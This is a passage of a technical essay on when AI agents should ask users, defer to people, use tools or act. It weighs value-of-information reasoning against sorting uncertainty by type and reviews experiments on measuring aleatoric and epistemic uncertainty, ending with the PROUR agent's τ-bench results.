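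An observation can reduce uncertainty without improving the agent's decision. An agent with ten minutes can reduce its uncertainty a little, on average, by scanning the error log. If the chance of a conflict is p, the expected loss is 4 + 96p from running the migration and 9 + 8p from calling the engineer, so calling is better when p is above 5.7%. After the scan, p is 50% if there is a warning and 10% if there isn't. The agent should call the engineer in both cases, so it gains nothing by scanning first. Similarly, a perfect forecast of the network would remove all the uncertainty left after a clean test, but it would be useless to an agent that has to migrate at that moment.

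According to *Proactive Service Agents* (2026), asking a question has no positive value as information unless the answer could change the agent's beliefs, its authorisation or the value of its later actions. This condition is necessary but not sufficient, since the log scan changes the agent's beliefs but not what it should do.

A small doubt can also matter more than a large one. Some systems choose the question that would most reduce the entropy of what the user might want. Suppose a customer asks a booking agent for a ticket to Paris. She is equally likely to want a window or an aisle seat, which is one bit of uncertainty, and the wrong seat would bother her about as much as losing 5 euros. There is also a 2% chance that she means Paris, Texas. That is only 0.14 bits, but a useless ticket would cost her 400 euros. Asking about the seat is worth 2.50 euros on average, and asking about the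 city is worth 8. An agent with one question should therefore ask about the city, even though asking about the seat would reduce entropy more.

Several recent systems apply Howard's idea to language-model agents. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) weigh the expected gain from a question against the effort the user needs to answer it. They object to confidence thresholds because someone must tune them for each task, and because some existing methods ignore the stakes. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026), the agent keeps a set of beliefs about the user's goal. A language model proposes several actions, and the agent picks the one with the highest expected reward. To evaluate a question, the agent simulates the user's answer, updates its beliefs, and works out how well it could then act. It subtracts a penalty for asking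 and compares the result with the value of acting immediately.

An agent that simulates the answer to a question may simulate it badly. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) avoids this problem in testing by using optimisation tasks that a program can solve exactly. The agent must produce a plan from incomplete records, while a person called the operator knows facts that are not in any record. The program can compute how much each missing fact matters, so nobody has to judge which questions were good. The agent should ask even if the request is clear, because only the operator knows the facts. A rule that agents should ask questions only about ambiguity, and use a search tool to find missing knowledge, doesn't clearly cover this case.

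Howard's idea also applies when reducible uncertainty is defined by the decision. In *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, Bickford Smith and colleagues point out that, for a learner that updates exactly by Bayes' rule, their estimate of how much new data would reduce uncertainty is the same as the "expected value of sample information" in older statistics. A designer who uses this definition has therefore computed the value of information, before subtracting its cost, and calling the uncertainty epistemic adds nothing to the calculation.

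### Equal risks that call for different responses

People who run agents often have a program watch each attempt, estimate the chance of failure, and step in when the estimate crosses a threshold. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) explain why this can go wrong even if every estimate is accurate. They describe two attempts with the same risk score of 0.82. In one, a stronger agent could still rescue the task, while in the other the task has become impossible for any agent. The right response is to hand over the first attempt and abandon the second, but a rule based only on the score must treat them alike.

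They replace the failure score with the intervention advantage. Let h be everything that has happened so far, and let Q_a(h) be the expected benefit, after costs, of taking action a at that point. The advantage of an intervention i is

τ_i(h) = Q_i(h) − Q_continue(h)

With only two choices, the watcher should intervene if this is positive. With several, such as continuing, handing over and giving up, it should compare the expected benefit of each. In the migration, the chance of failure is 28% both when the agent has ten minutes and untested records and when it has a bad network and clean records. Calling the engineer has an advantage of 28 − 11 = 17 in the first case and 28 − 33 = −5 in the second.

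Zhang and colleagues also give a way to judge any summary of an agent's situation, such as a risk score. A summary is sufficient for control if somebody who sees only the summary can always choose a best action. It fails if it groups situations that need different actions, and the loss is how much worse the best decisions are with the summary alone than with full information.

Suppose half of an agent's migrations are of the ten-minute kind and half have the bad network. If the agent could tell them apart, it would call the engineer for the first kind and run the second, at an average cost of (11 + 28) / 2 = 19.5. If it saw only "28%", its best option would be to call the engineer every time, at an average cost of (11 + 33) / 2 = 22, which is 2.5 more per migration. Better calibration, meaning adjusting the scores to match the actual failure rates, wouldn't help, because 28% is already correct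 for both kinds. More generally, an adjustment that keeps the scores in the same order leaves the same set of threshold rules to choose from.

Zhang and colleagues replayed agents to the same point several times, trying each action in turn, and found that training the program that watches them on the results of intervening removed most of the loss. Lin and colleagues add that Chow's rule is the special case in which giving up is the only alternative and always has the same value. In that case, the benefit of intervening rises steadily with the risk, so a threshold on the risk is enough to decide when to intervene.

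Adding the type label to the risk score helps because it separates the ten-minute migration, whose risk comes mostly from missing knowledge, from the one on the bad network, whose risk comes entirely from chance. But the score and label together don't determine the best action. The two cases with a bad network have the same risk and label, and the engineer is worth calling only if she has the backup line. When the records are untested, the risk and label are also the same whether the agent has ten minutes or an hour, but the best action is to call her if it has ten minutes and to run the test if it has an hour.

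An intervention can also do harm, which the examples so far leave out. An engineer may break a migration that would have worked, and an interruption may throw an agent off course. *Accurate Failure Prediction in Agents Does Not Imply Effective Failure Prevention* (2026) gives a simple rule for this. Suppose an agent would fail with probability p, and an intervention rescues a share r of the failures but spoils a share d of the successes. It does more good than harm only if p × r is greater than (1 − p) × d, which means that p must exceed

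p* = d / (r + d)

If an intervention rescues 40% of failures and spoils 20% of successes, p* is one third, so nobody should use it on an agent with a 28% risk of failure. The paper recommends estimating the two rates beforehand by running 50 to 100 tasks with and without the intervention. Neither rate depends on why the agent is uncertain. The rule gives a rescue and a spoiled success equal weight and ignores the person's time, so a designer who wants to weigh them differently or count that time needs the full comparison of losses.

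### Mistakes that can be undone

The losses above assume that a failure is final. Suppose instead that the database can roll back a failed migration, so that a failure adds a loss of only 3 for the lost time. If an agent with ten minutes calls the engineer first, its expected loss is 5 + 2 + 0.04 × 3 ≈ 7.1. If it tries the migration first and calls her only after a failure, the 28% chance of failure adds 0.28 × (3 + 5) ≈ 2.2 for the lost time and the inspection. Repairs still add 2, and drops on the later attempt add almost nothing, so the total is about 4.3. The agent should now try the migration before calling her, although its uncertainty is the same as when calling her first was better.

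Like the retries, the rollback lets the agent learn from an attempt and lose little if it fails. *Rational Clarification* includes the same effect in its estimate of the loss from acting, by counting the chance that the user will see the action and correct it. If an assistant puts the wrong cup on the table, the user will soon correct it, and this may take less of the user's time than answering a question would. But if the assistant emails the wrong person, a correction comes too late to prevent the harm.

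Lin and colleagues describe deferral over many steps as an optimal-stopping problem, which means choosing the best moment to stop waiting. An agent that waits may find out whether it needs help, but it may also take a step that nobody can reverse. Handing over is therefore most useful before a step such as deleting the old database, because even an accurate warning may be useless afterwards.

*Interpretable learning-to-defer for sequential decision-making*, by Joshi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, considers systems that recommend a series of treatments, where a side effect may appear only later. A system that compares losses one step at a time would wait to hand over until the patient was visibly getting worse. The paper's system hands over early when delaying would not improve the long-term result.

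*ReDAct* (Piatrashyn, Kotelevskii and colleagues, 2026) applies deferral over many steps to language models. Its agent moves through simulated homes and mazes, where a single wrong step, such as walking into lava, can end the attempt. A small, cheap model proposes each action. If its uncertainty about the action exceeds a threshold, a larger and more expensive model reasons about the step from scratch and decides instead. Control then returns to the small model. The larger model handled only about 15% of the steps, but in the simulated homes the agent performed as well as when the larger model decided every step.

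The uncertainty score comes from the probabilities that the small model gives to the words of its proposed action, and it does not separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty. This is reasonable when the helper is usually better at the same task, because any doubt is then some reason to call it, but less reasonable when the helper is a person who can help with only some doubts. The score also ignores the stakes, so a model choosing between two equally good routes may get the same score as one that is unsure what to do at the edge of the lava. The threshold comes from a target of about five calls to the larger model per attempt, so it reflects what the developers want to spend on average, not how harmful a mistake at a particular step would be.

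### The case for sorting by type

An agent often lacks the numbers it needs to compare expected losses. Someone has to assign a loss to each outcome, such as 100 for a failure and 5 for an interruption, and *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* acknowledges that it can be hard in practice to know which loss function to use. The agent must also estimate what the person would know, and it may have to do all this several times a minute. A rule with three branches avoids most of this work.

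Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, makes the strongest practical case for sorting uncertainty by type. Many developers use commercial models that don't reveal their internal probabilities, and running a model several times at every step is impractical for them. Matsnev has the model write two numbers along with each action, one for its confidence that the action will help and one for how incompletely the user has specified the request. If the second number crosses a threshold, the agent asks for clarification. This takes one run per step and no training. The model also records an explanation for each number, so the agent can refer back to it and a person can later see why the agent asked or didn't.

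Sorting uncertainty by type also helps an agent decide whom to consult. Lin and colleagues note that an agent can't learn what a user meant by searching a database, and that asking users about facts they don't know only tries their patience. An agent with a single uncertainty score can't tell these cases apart. In Matsnev's example, a customer asks for a shirt without giving a size or colour. The agent may have low confidence because the shop sells many similar shirts or because the customer hasn't said which one she wants, and it should ask her only in the second case.

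These advantages are real, but they come from sorting uncertainty by who has the missing information. Matsnev's two numbers don't correspond to aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, and the paper cites Kirchhof and colleagues' argument that this distinction breaks down for agents. A designer gets the same short rule and the same readable record from the labels "the user knows", "a tool can find out" and "a colleague knows". When the risk is inherent, by definition nobody has the missing information, so there is no one to ask, yet the type-based rule has the agent call somebody in that case.

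A rough answer to "could the engineer help, and by how much?" is also often enough. The ten-minute agent estimated the chance of a conflict at 25%, but it would have been right to call her at any chance above 5.7%. After the clean test, it would have been right not to call her however likely the network was to drop, as long as she could do nothing about it. A designer who wants a simple rule could have the agent hand over the decision when someone within reach has useful knowledge or abilities that it lacks and a mistake would be serious and hard to undo.

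Where estimates are too poor even for this, some simple protections don't use uncertainty. Lin and colleagues discuss capability gating, which withholds whole classes of irreversible operations, such as deleting a database, from an agent before it starts, so the agent doesn't need to judge correctly when those operations would be risky.

### Who may accept the risk

An agent may have reason to defer to someone because the risk is hers to accept, regardless of what she knows or can do. Suppose the test has found no conflict, and the agent is about to run the migration with a 4% chance of failure. The engineer can't help, but the owner of the company might still object that nobody asked her.

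Part of the owner's objection is about information the agent may lack. She may know, for example, that a failure this week would lose her largest customer, in which case the agent's figure of 100 for a failure is wrong. Asking her then has an ordinary value of information. The agent may also not know her attitude to risk. If a specialist firm offered to do the migration with no risk for 9, an agent that compares averages would refuse, since running the migration itself costs only 4 on average. But the owner might well prefer a certain cost of 9 to a small chance of losing 100.

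Philosophers disagree about what an agent should do with such a preference. According to *Taking Risks on Behalf of Another* (2022), a growing number of decision theorists think that rational people who value every outcome in the same way may still differ in how much they dislike risk. This leaves open which attitude to risk somebody should use when choosing for another person. It might be any reasonable attitude the chooser likes, one that everybody must use when choosing for others, or the attitude of the person being chosen for. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) raises the question for AI agents. Most people are somewhat averse to risk, so an agent acting for them should presumably be too, but the paper finds it unclear whether this is correct, how a developer would build it in, or what would justify it.

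Part of the objection would remain even if the agent could predict the owner's answer perfectly, so knowing her well would not be enough for it to stop asking. Similarly, a surgeon who is certain that a patient would agree to an operation still has to ask. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* entry describes how doctors moved during the twentieth century from assuming that "doctor knows best" towards putting patients in charge of their own care. *Agentic Artifact Creation* (2026) also separates correctness from authority for AI systems that produce documents, designs and software, because "a model may be certain about a decision it has no right to make".

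Risks to other people raise the same issue. The customers whose records may disappear have not agreed to that risk. Smith, in *Probability, Normalcy and the Right against Risk Imposition*, reports that many philosophers accept a right not to be exposed to a risk of harm, as well as a right not to be harmed. It is hard to say what this right covers, because almost everything people do puts somebody at some risk, and a right against all of it would forbid driving to work. Similarly, an agent that asked everybody affected by every small risk could do almost nothing.

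Smith proposes distinguishing two ideas of risk, one based on probability and the other on what is normal. Roughly, an event is abnormal if it would call for a special explanation. The collapse of a sound bridge would need one, but a particular ticket winning a fair lottery would not, however unlikely it was. If this is right, the kind of risk may matter morally as well as its size. But Smith's distinction does not match the one between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, so it does not support a rule by type of uncertainty. If somebody picks one of a thousand sealed boxes and it turns out to contain a bomb, no special explanation is needed, even though the uncertainty was epistemic, since the bomb's position was a fixed fact that anyone could have checked.

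The owner's right to refuse a risk doesn't depend on whether the uncertainty is aleatoric or epistemic either. She has as much right to refuse the 25% risk of a hidden conflict as the 4% risk of a network drop, and the same right to refuse a fee that she is certain to pay. Her right depends on who would bear the loss, how large it is, and what that person has already agreed to. The type-based rule has the agent ask a person at the right moment only in the sense that, once the agent has cheaply reduced the risk as far as it can, the only question left is whether to accept the rest. That order is sensible, because an agent that asks the owner to accept a 28% risk when a test costing 2 would remove most of it is asking too early.

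The agent must also ask the right person. The engineer may know the most about the records but have no authority to risk them, while the owner has that authority but may know nothing about databases. The instruction "hand over to a human" leaves unclear which of them the agent should call, and an agent that asks the engineer for permission gets neither help nor consent.

*Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) notes that institutions already delegate authority by agreeing on rules in advance, so people don't have to approve every action separately. It proposes a "delegation envelope" for AI agents. An action falls inside the envelope if it passes four tests: what the request means, whether there is enough evidence, whether the agent has followed the right procedure, and whether the institution permits the action. The agent acts freely inside the envelope, asks at its edge, and passes the matter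 up or does nothing outside it. The more serious the action, the more confident the agent must be that the action passes all four tests.

The owner could therefore give the agent standing permission to run any migration that has passed its test, provided that the remaining chance of failure is below 5% and a backup exists. The agent would then run tonight's migration with her consent and without calling anybody. If a bad network raised the risk to 28%, the agent would have to ask her, although the engineer still couldn't help. Running would still have the lowest expected loss under the figures above, so the only reason to call would be that the owner never agreed to a risk of that size.

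## Experiments on whether the two kinds can be measured apart

A deferral rule based on the kind of uncertainty needs a score for each kind, and the two scores must respond to different things. Researchers have tested whether existing scores do, mostly on image classifiers, where they can compare many methods on the same images, and more recently on language models.

### Scores that rise and fall together

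Most of these tests use the entropy formula with a network's weights as the latent variable. Researchers can't list every plausible set of weights, so they take a sample, often a deep ensemble, which is several copies of a network trained from different random starting points. Under the formula, the uncertainty about a picture is aleatoric if every copy gives it a 50% chance of showing a cat and a 50% chance of showing a dog, and epistemic if half the copies are sure it shows a cat and half are sure it shows a dog.

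Early experiments on small tasks had trouble separating the two kinds. Valdenegro-Toro and Saromo Mori (2022), in *A Deeper Look into Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Disentanglement*, trained networks on a noisy curve between 0 and 10, where the noise grew with distance from zero, and then had them predict between 10 and 15. Ensembles and Flipout, a method that draws the weights from a learned distribution, predicted a constant amount of noise there. That error is understandable, since the training data don't show that the noise keeps growing. But Flipout also estimated zero epistemic uncertainty for some inputs unlike its training data, which is clearly wrong. Ensembles separated the two kinds best.

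*Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh, 2024) reports a much larger comparison of 19 methods on 13 tasks. It used ImageNet, which has photographs in 1,000 categories, and CIFAR-10, which has small pictures in ten. Twelve of the methods produce a spread of predictions that the formula can split into aleatoric and epistemic scores. On ImageNet, the rank correlation between the two scores was between 0.78 and 0.99 for all twelve, where 1 would mean that both scores put the pictures in the same order. On CIFAR-10, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of them.

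Kirchhof and colleagues give the range as 0.8 to 0.999. They also report that aleatoric scores were about as good as epistemic ones at detecting corrupted images, which researchers usually treat as an epistemic task. Epistemic scores were about as good as aleatoric ones at predicting where human annotators disagreed.

The swap is weaker evidence than it seems. Blurring a picture makes it unfamiliar to the network but also removes detail, so a good aleatoric score ought to rise too. Some correlation between the two scores is also unavoidable, because ImageNet contains fewer ambiguous pictures than clear ones, which leaves networks with more epistemic uncertainty about them. Mucsányi and colleagues estimate that this accounts for a correlation of at most 0.45, but they calculate that figure from the networks' epistemic scores, which are among the scores being tested.

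They also found a correlation of only 0.15 between the entropy of an ordinary network's prediction and the Mahalanobis score, which measures how far a picture lies from the training pictures in the network's internal representation. The Mahalanobis score was the best at spotting corrupted pictures and was unrelated to disagreement among annotators. However, its developers' method includes tuning on examples of corruption, and its lead vanished when the corruption was one level more severe than in those examples. These results show that two scores can respond to different things, but not that either is a good general measure of its kind of uncertainty.

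### Changing one kind at a time

Accurate scores for aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty will be correlated if the pictures that are hard to read are also the rare ones. De Jong, Sburlea and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Orthogonality as the Blind-Spot of Uncertainty Disentanglement*, therefore reject correlation between the scores as a test of whether they separate the two kinds. They also point out that a score for total uncertainty would follow both kinds without separating them.

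Their own test is designed to change one kind of uncertainty at a time. In the first experiment they train a network on between 1% and 100% of its data, which should change only the epistemic uncertainty. In the second they shuffle a growing share of the labels, which should change only the aleatoric uncertainty. The epistemic score should follow the network's error rate only in the first experiment, and the aleatoric score only in the second.

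On four small datasets, no method passed completely. The table gives the absolute value of the correlation with the error rate for two larger tests of ensembles with the entropy formula.

| Score and experiment | Ideal | Trained from scratch on ImageNet | Pretrained on ImageNet, then adapted to CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epistemic, amount of data varies | 1 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Epistemic, label noise varies | 0 | 0.02 | over 0.9 |
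| Aleatoric, label noise varies | 1 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| Aleatoric, amount of data varies | 0 | 0.95 | over 0.9 |

The ensemble trained from scratch had a good epistemic score, but its aleatoric score failed. In the pretrained ensemble the two scores were almost completely mixed up, and the epistemic one was very small. Its three copies all started from the same pretrained weights, so there was little to make their predictions differ. de Jong and colleagues suggest that pretraining also affected the earlier ImageNet results. But pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because by their account the CIFAR-10 networks in that comparison were trained from scratch, and those networks' scores were even more strongly correlated.

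Even a perfect calculation would fail part of this test. A learner who has no idea of a coin's bias has an aleatoric estimate of 0.72 bits. If the coin is in fact fair, practice tosses will raise that estimate toward one bit as the learner finds out how random the coin is. More data can therefore change an aleatoric score for good reason. Noise can also add to epistemic uncertainty. If measurements of a bridge's concrete scatter twice as widely, the average of the same number of samples is twice as uncertain. A correlation also doesn't show the size of a change, so a small and correct response could look like a serious failure.

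The test also evaluates whole datasets, and de Jong and colleagues acknowledge that passing it may not be enough for individual inputs, which are what an agent has to decide about. In their motivating example, a network that can't classify a picture because the object is unfamiliar should ask a person. If the object is hidden, the uncertainty is aleatoric and the network should take another picture. The second picture then reduces uncertainty that is supposed to be irreducible, which is a separate problem for a rule that chooses actions by type of uncertainty.

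### Why trained copies can agree and still not know

Young tested ensembles on the loaded coin in the drawer, a problem where the epistemic term is known to stay at 0.368 nats however many table records the learner has. Young trained eight small networks and estimated the term from how much they disagreed. Averaged over ten repeats, the estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 by the end, although the networks had learned nothing about the drawer coin in between.

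The estimate collapsed because training rewards good forecasts, and 50% is the best forecast for a learner that can't tell which way the coin is loaded. Each network moved towards 50%, and the formula counts eight matching forecasts of 50% as purely aleatoric uncertainty. An ensemble that represented the uncertainty about which way the coin was loaded would have had half its members predicting heads at 90% and half at 10%.

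The copies differed only in their random starting points, so their disagreement measured how much those starting points still mattered after training. They all lacked the same fact. Similarly, eight travel agents who have read the same uninformative reviews of a hotel may all say there is a 50% chance of a step at the entrance, but their agreement is no evidence that they know whether there is one.

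Disagreement can also be too large. A network with more weights than training examples can fit its data exactly in many ways, and its starting weights partly determine which fit it reaches. Young proves that, for a simple linear predictor, the variance among copies grows with the square of the scale of the starting weights. Doubling the scale quadruples the reported epistemic uncertainty, although the data and the learner's actual uncertainty are unchanged.

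Disagreement between an ensemble's copies may still be informative after rescaling. *JUCAL* adjusts an ensemble with two constants, one for the uncertainty within each copy and one for the disagreement between copies. It picks the constants that give the best predictions on held-out examples. On text-classification tasks, this reduced the prediction loss by up to 15% compared with standard calibration methods. In some cases, an ensemble of five adjusted this way did better than one of 50 adjusted with a single constant.

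No such adjustment would help with the drawer coin, because multiplying a disagreement of zero by any constant gives zero. Held-out tosses of the table coin would not reveal a problem.

### Language models with a single set of weights

Training a large language model is so expensive that developers usually have only one, with no others whose predictions they can compare with its own. The entropy formula then counts all the model's uncertainty as aleatoric, so developers need a substitute for the ensemble.

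Some researchers approximate how the answer would vary over other plausible weights. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) uses a recent approximation of this kind and describes it as the only known variance-based method that is computationally practical for models of this size. According to *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-based Uncertainty* (2025), the aleatoric part of a model's internal states may be far larger than the epistemic part if the data tightly constrain the weights and the network amplifies the randomness of each word it generates. But the drawer experiment shows that a model with tightly constrained weights can still lack the relevant facts.

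Hou and colleagues detect ambiguous questions by varying the input instead of the weights (*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling*, 2023). Their method generates several clarified versions of a question, collects the model's answers to each, and treats the entropy removed by the clarifications as aleatoric uncertainty.

Hou and colleagues' method counts any uncertainty that remains after clarification as epistemic. They acknowledge that this differs from the traditional definition and assumes that ambiguity is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty. If a user asks how a fair coin will land, the question is already clear, so clarification would not help, and the method would classify the full bit of uncertainty as epistemic.

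*Can Multiple Responses from an LLM Reveal the Sources of Its Uncertainty?* (2025) describes a method that tries to identify which piece of knowledge the model lacks. An agent could act on that more easily than on a label of "aleatoric" or "epistemic", since it would know what to look up. The method relies on differences between the model's responses, so it has nothing to analyse when the model gives the same wrong answer every time.

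Another approach is to test whether a language model copies a hint about the next word. In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) have a model list likely next words for a text. For each candidate, they prompt the model with the text followed by that word, a new-document marker, and the original text again. They expected the model to copy the hint when it lacked a fact, and to keep spreading probability over several words when it had learned that many could follow.

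The test worked moderately well on one family of models, LLaMA. The measure was AUC, the chance that the test ranks a random epistemic case above a random aleatoric one, which is 0.5 for guessing. For a LLaMA model with 7 billion weights, the test's AUC was about 0.7, while ranking by the model's original entropy gave 0.56 or less. The test's AUC fell to 0.56 without the marker, and it was close to 0.5 on another family, Pythia. In a toy version, the model copied wrong hints as readily as right ones, so an agent can't use the test to find out which answer is correct.

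### What probes on internal states detect

Ahdritz and colleagues got much better results with probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Training the probes required text labeled by whether it has essentially one right continuation, like "Vänern is the largest lake in", or many, like "Vänern is". Nobody has labeled ordinary text this way, so the team used a larger model from the same family as a stand-in for the truth. Where the small model was unsure and the larger one was almost certain, they counted the uncertainty as epistemic, and where both were unsure, as aleatoric.

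The probes reached an AUC of 0.93 to 0.94 on Wikipedia text for the 7-billion-weight model. The small model's own entropy had an AUC of only 0.54, because the researchers had picked cases where that entropy was similar. Probes trained on Wikipedia also worked on computer code, parliamentary proceedings and question-and-answer forums, with AUCs between 0.79 and 0.88. These tests left out words on which the larger model was only slightly unsure. Including them reduced accuracy from the high 80s to about 75% in one pairing.

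This is good evidence that a model's internal states contain information about the source of its uncertainty as well as the amount. But "unknowable" in this experiment means unknown to a particular larger model. If that model also lacks a fact, the label is aleatoric, though a still larger model might change it. If the model used for labeling is confidently wrong, the label is epistemic. In Young's terms, the probe predicts what one acquisition class, switching to the larger model, would achieve, not what a search would find. Neither model can determine from its training whether tonight's plane is late, but an agent with access to the airline's system can check.

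The probes also predict the next word of a text, not whether a model can answer a question. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) tests a method that asks a model whether it can answer a question and combines the probabilities of "yes" read from many of its internal states, without having it write an answer. A question counts as answerable if the model gets it right when it always picks its most likely next word. For a model with 3.8 billion weights, the AUC was about 0.65 on trivia and 0.61 on science questions, which is better than guessing but too low for an agent to rely on alone.

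Researchers disagree about which kind of uncertainty such work measures. Chen and colleagues say their work measures mostly epistemic uncertainty, whereas *Inducing Artificial Uncertainty in Language Models* (2026) treats an earlier probe for answerable and unanswerable questions as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty. "Unanswerable" can mean either that the model lacks a fact or that the text leaves out something essential.

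The test questions can mix still more cases. *Epistemic Observability in Language Models* (2026) uses 100 "unknowable" prompts, including ones about people who don't exist, fictional diseases and future events. By looking up a disease, an agent could often find that it is fictional, but it could learn the outcome of a future event only by waiting. A probe that separated these prompts from ordinary factual questions would not show whether the agent should look something up or wait.

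*Measuring Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in LLMs* (2025) compares uncertainty scores on one chatbot, Llama-2-7b-chat. Scores based on the model's word probabilities did well on familiar kinds of question. On unfamiliar ones, measures of distance from known data and the model's own estimate that its answer was true did better. The paper interprets the first result as showing which scores are good at measuring aleatoric uncertainty, and the second as showing which are good at measuring epistemic uncertainty. But familiar kinds of question can easily include facts that the model never learned, so the results only show where each score works and don't establish which kind of uncertainty it measures.

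### Poor estimators or undefined quantities

The failures above might mean that the scores are poor estimates of quantities that exist, or that there are no definite quantities to estimate. Researchers can tell which is true when they construct the problem themselves and know the right answer.

Lail (2026), in *Decomposing LLM-Judge Uncertainty to Target Expert Labels*, tested whether the two kinds can be measured separately, using 500 simulated three-sided dice. The language model GPT-5.6-terra read an informative or uninformative description of each die and predicted how the die would land over 100 rolls. A small statistical model was fitted to learn how much weight to give the language model's prediction for each sort of description, then combined that prediction with up to ten actual rolls. The epistemic score had a correlation of 0.66 with the actual error and only 0.08 with the true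 randomness of the die. The aleatoric score had a correlation of 0.45 with the randomness and −0.12 with the error.

As the number of rolls grew, the average epistemic score fell from 0.190 to 0.052, while the aleatoric score stayed close to its true value. The statistical model and the rolls produced this separation. The language model's stated confidence was useless, averaging 91 out of 100 when the description contained no information and 0.4 when the description contained only the fact that the die was weighted.

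Lail then tried the method on 3,113 pairs of sentences, each labelled by 100 people who often disagreed. Sending experts the 10% of pairs with the highest epistemic scores removed 83% more error than choosing pairs by total uncertainty. But choosing the pairs with the fewest existing labels did almost as well. All the pairs were about equally unfamiliar to the language model, so the score mostly reflected how many labels each pair already had. The dice experiment is therefore better evidence than this one that the two kinds of uncertainty can be measured apart.

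*Credal Concept Bottleneck Models for Epistemic-Aleatoric Uncertainty Decomposition* (2026) reports a similar separation in models that predict human-readable features before giving an answer. The epistemic score followed the models' errors, while the aleatoric score was nearly the same for right and wrong predictions. The aleatoric score followed human disagreement only on datasets that recorded it, so developers may need records of disagreement to get a useful aleatoric score.

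Wizgall, Tirpitz and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth Framework for Uncertainty Disentanglement with Posterior Risk*, built 13 datasets from real inputs and simulated outcomes. Because they knew how they had generated the outcomes, they could calculate the true uncertainty given the training sample. They tested 17 methods against these true values rather than on stand-in tasks such as spotting unfamiliar inputs, because a score can do well on such a task without being a correct estimate.

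Their definition of epistemic uncertainty includes the error in the system's own prediction. Suppose the noise in an outcome has a variance of 4, the plausible true averages have a variance of 1, and the system's prediction is 2 away from their centre. The aleatoric part is 4 and the epistemic part is 1 + 2² = 5. A method that measures only the spread of the plausible averages would give an epistemic part of 1, even if it measured that spread perfectly. Most of the 17 methods missed the systematic error in their own predictions in this way. Two methods based on Gaussian processes, which assign probabilities to whole curves, came closest to the truth.

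These experiments count against the claim that the quantities are always undefined. In each, the researchers fixed the model, the data and the definition, so the quantity has a correct value, and some estimates come reasonably close to it. The drawer experiment supports the same conclusion, because the ensemble's estimate can be wrong only if there is a true value, which here is 0.368 nats.

Kirchhof and colleagues cite a statistical argument, based on the width of the prediction interval, that aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty don't add up even for a straight line fitted to data. If the noise has a standard deviation of 3 and the error in the fitted line has a standard deviation of 4, the total standard deviation is 5, not 7. But the variances do add up (9 + 16 = 25), so the argument rules out reporting the split as interval widths, not the split itself.

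Their stronger argument is that rival definitions assign the trick coin either one bit of epistemic uncertainty or almost none. This disagreement doesn't depend on estimation, so better estimators can't settle it. A low benchmark score also doesn't show whether the estimate or the benchmark's definition is wrong.

An agent's designer can avoid much of this by choosing a target she can check. She can try clarifying questions and searches on a sample of tasks, and measure whether a score predicts that a question will change the answer or that a search will correct it. Mucsányi and colleagues reached a similar view from their image tests, where no single score was best at everything. They recommend specifying the task an uncertainty score is for, then choosing the score that does it best.

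## Experiments with agents that ask, check or act

Several teams have built agents that decide at each step whether to ask the user, look something up or go ahead. They run the agents on simulated tasks and count how many the agents complete, a result that doesn't depend on how uncertainty is defined. *Clarify the User or Verify the World?* has the fullest test of sorting uncertainty by type. Its system, PROUR, asks the user about aleatoric uncertainty and checks epistemic uncertainty with read-only tools.

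### How PROUR sorts its uncertainty

PROUR measures the agent's uncertainty about its own next action. It uses the same entropy formula as researchers who study classifiers, with the next action A in place of the outcome and the user's goal G in place of the network's weights:

H(A) = I(A; G) + H(A | G)

For a classifier, the mutual information is the epistemic part of the uncertainty. PROUR calls it aleatoric, because in its setting the mutual information measures how much the next action depends on what the user wants, and calls the remaining entropy epistemic.

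Nobody can list every goal a user might have, so a language model writes five plausible readings of the conversation so far. Under each reading it proposes four next actions, such as a search with particular dates. The system pools these proposals and has the model score how likely each one is under each reading. If p_k stands for the resulting probabilities under reading k, and p̄ for their average over the five readings, then

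aleatoric = H(p̄) − (1/5) Σ H(p_k)

epistemic = (1/5) Σ H(p_k)

Suppose a customer asks an airline's agent to move her to a later flight. Of five readings of her request, three have her leaving later the same day and two have her leaving the next day. Under each reading, the agent is sure which day's flights to search. Averaging over the readings gives 60% to one search and 40% to the other, which is an entropy of 0.67 nats. All of it counts as aleatoric because the agent is certain within each reading. Now suppose all five readings agree on the day, but under each of them the agent gives equal probability to changing the booking at once and first looking up whether her fare allows changes. Averaging then adds no uncertainty to that of the separate readings, so the aleatoric part is zero and the whole 0.69 nats is epistemic.

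If the aleatoric score is above 0.25, the agent asks the user a question. If it isn't, but the epistemic score is above 0.20, the agent checks with its tools. Otherwise it acts. The researchers chose these thresholds using 240 steps from past conversations, which they labelled with the help of a language model.

A smaller model, with 1.7 billion weights, writes the question or the lookup request. In training, it was rewarded when the reply raised the probability it assigned to the correct target. The target was the customer's true goal when the model asked the customer a question, and the next action in a reference solution when it requested a lookup.

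### What the sorting added

The main test compared PROUR with four simpler set-ups on τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Each set-up ran three times on each of 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks. The same 8-billion-parameter language model played the agent and the customer, estimated the uncertainty and answered the lookup requests.

| Set-up | Shop tasks completed | Airline tasks completed | Average | Steps per task |
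|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent alone | 16.8% | 18.0% | 17.4% | 28.9 |
| Checking only | 15.7% | 30.0% | 22.9% | 30.7 |
| Asking only | 24.3% | 26.0% | 25.2% | 23.2 |
| Prompted router | 23.5% | 28.0% | 25.8% | 23.4 |
| PROUR | 27.0% | 29.3% | 28.2% | 21.3 |

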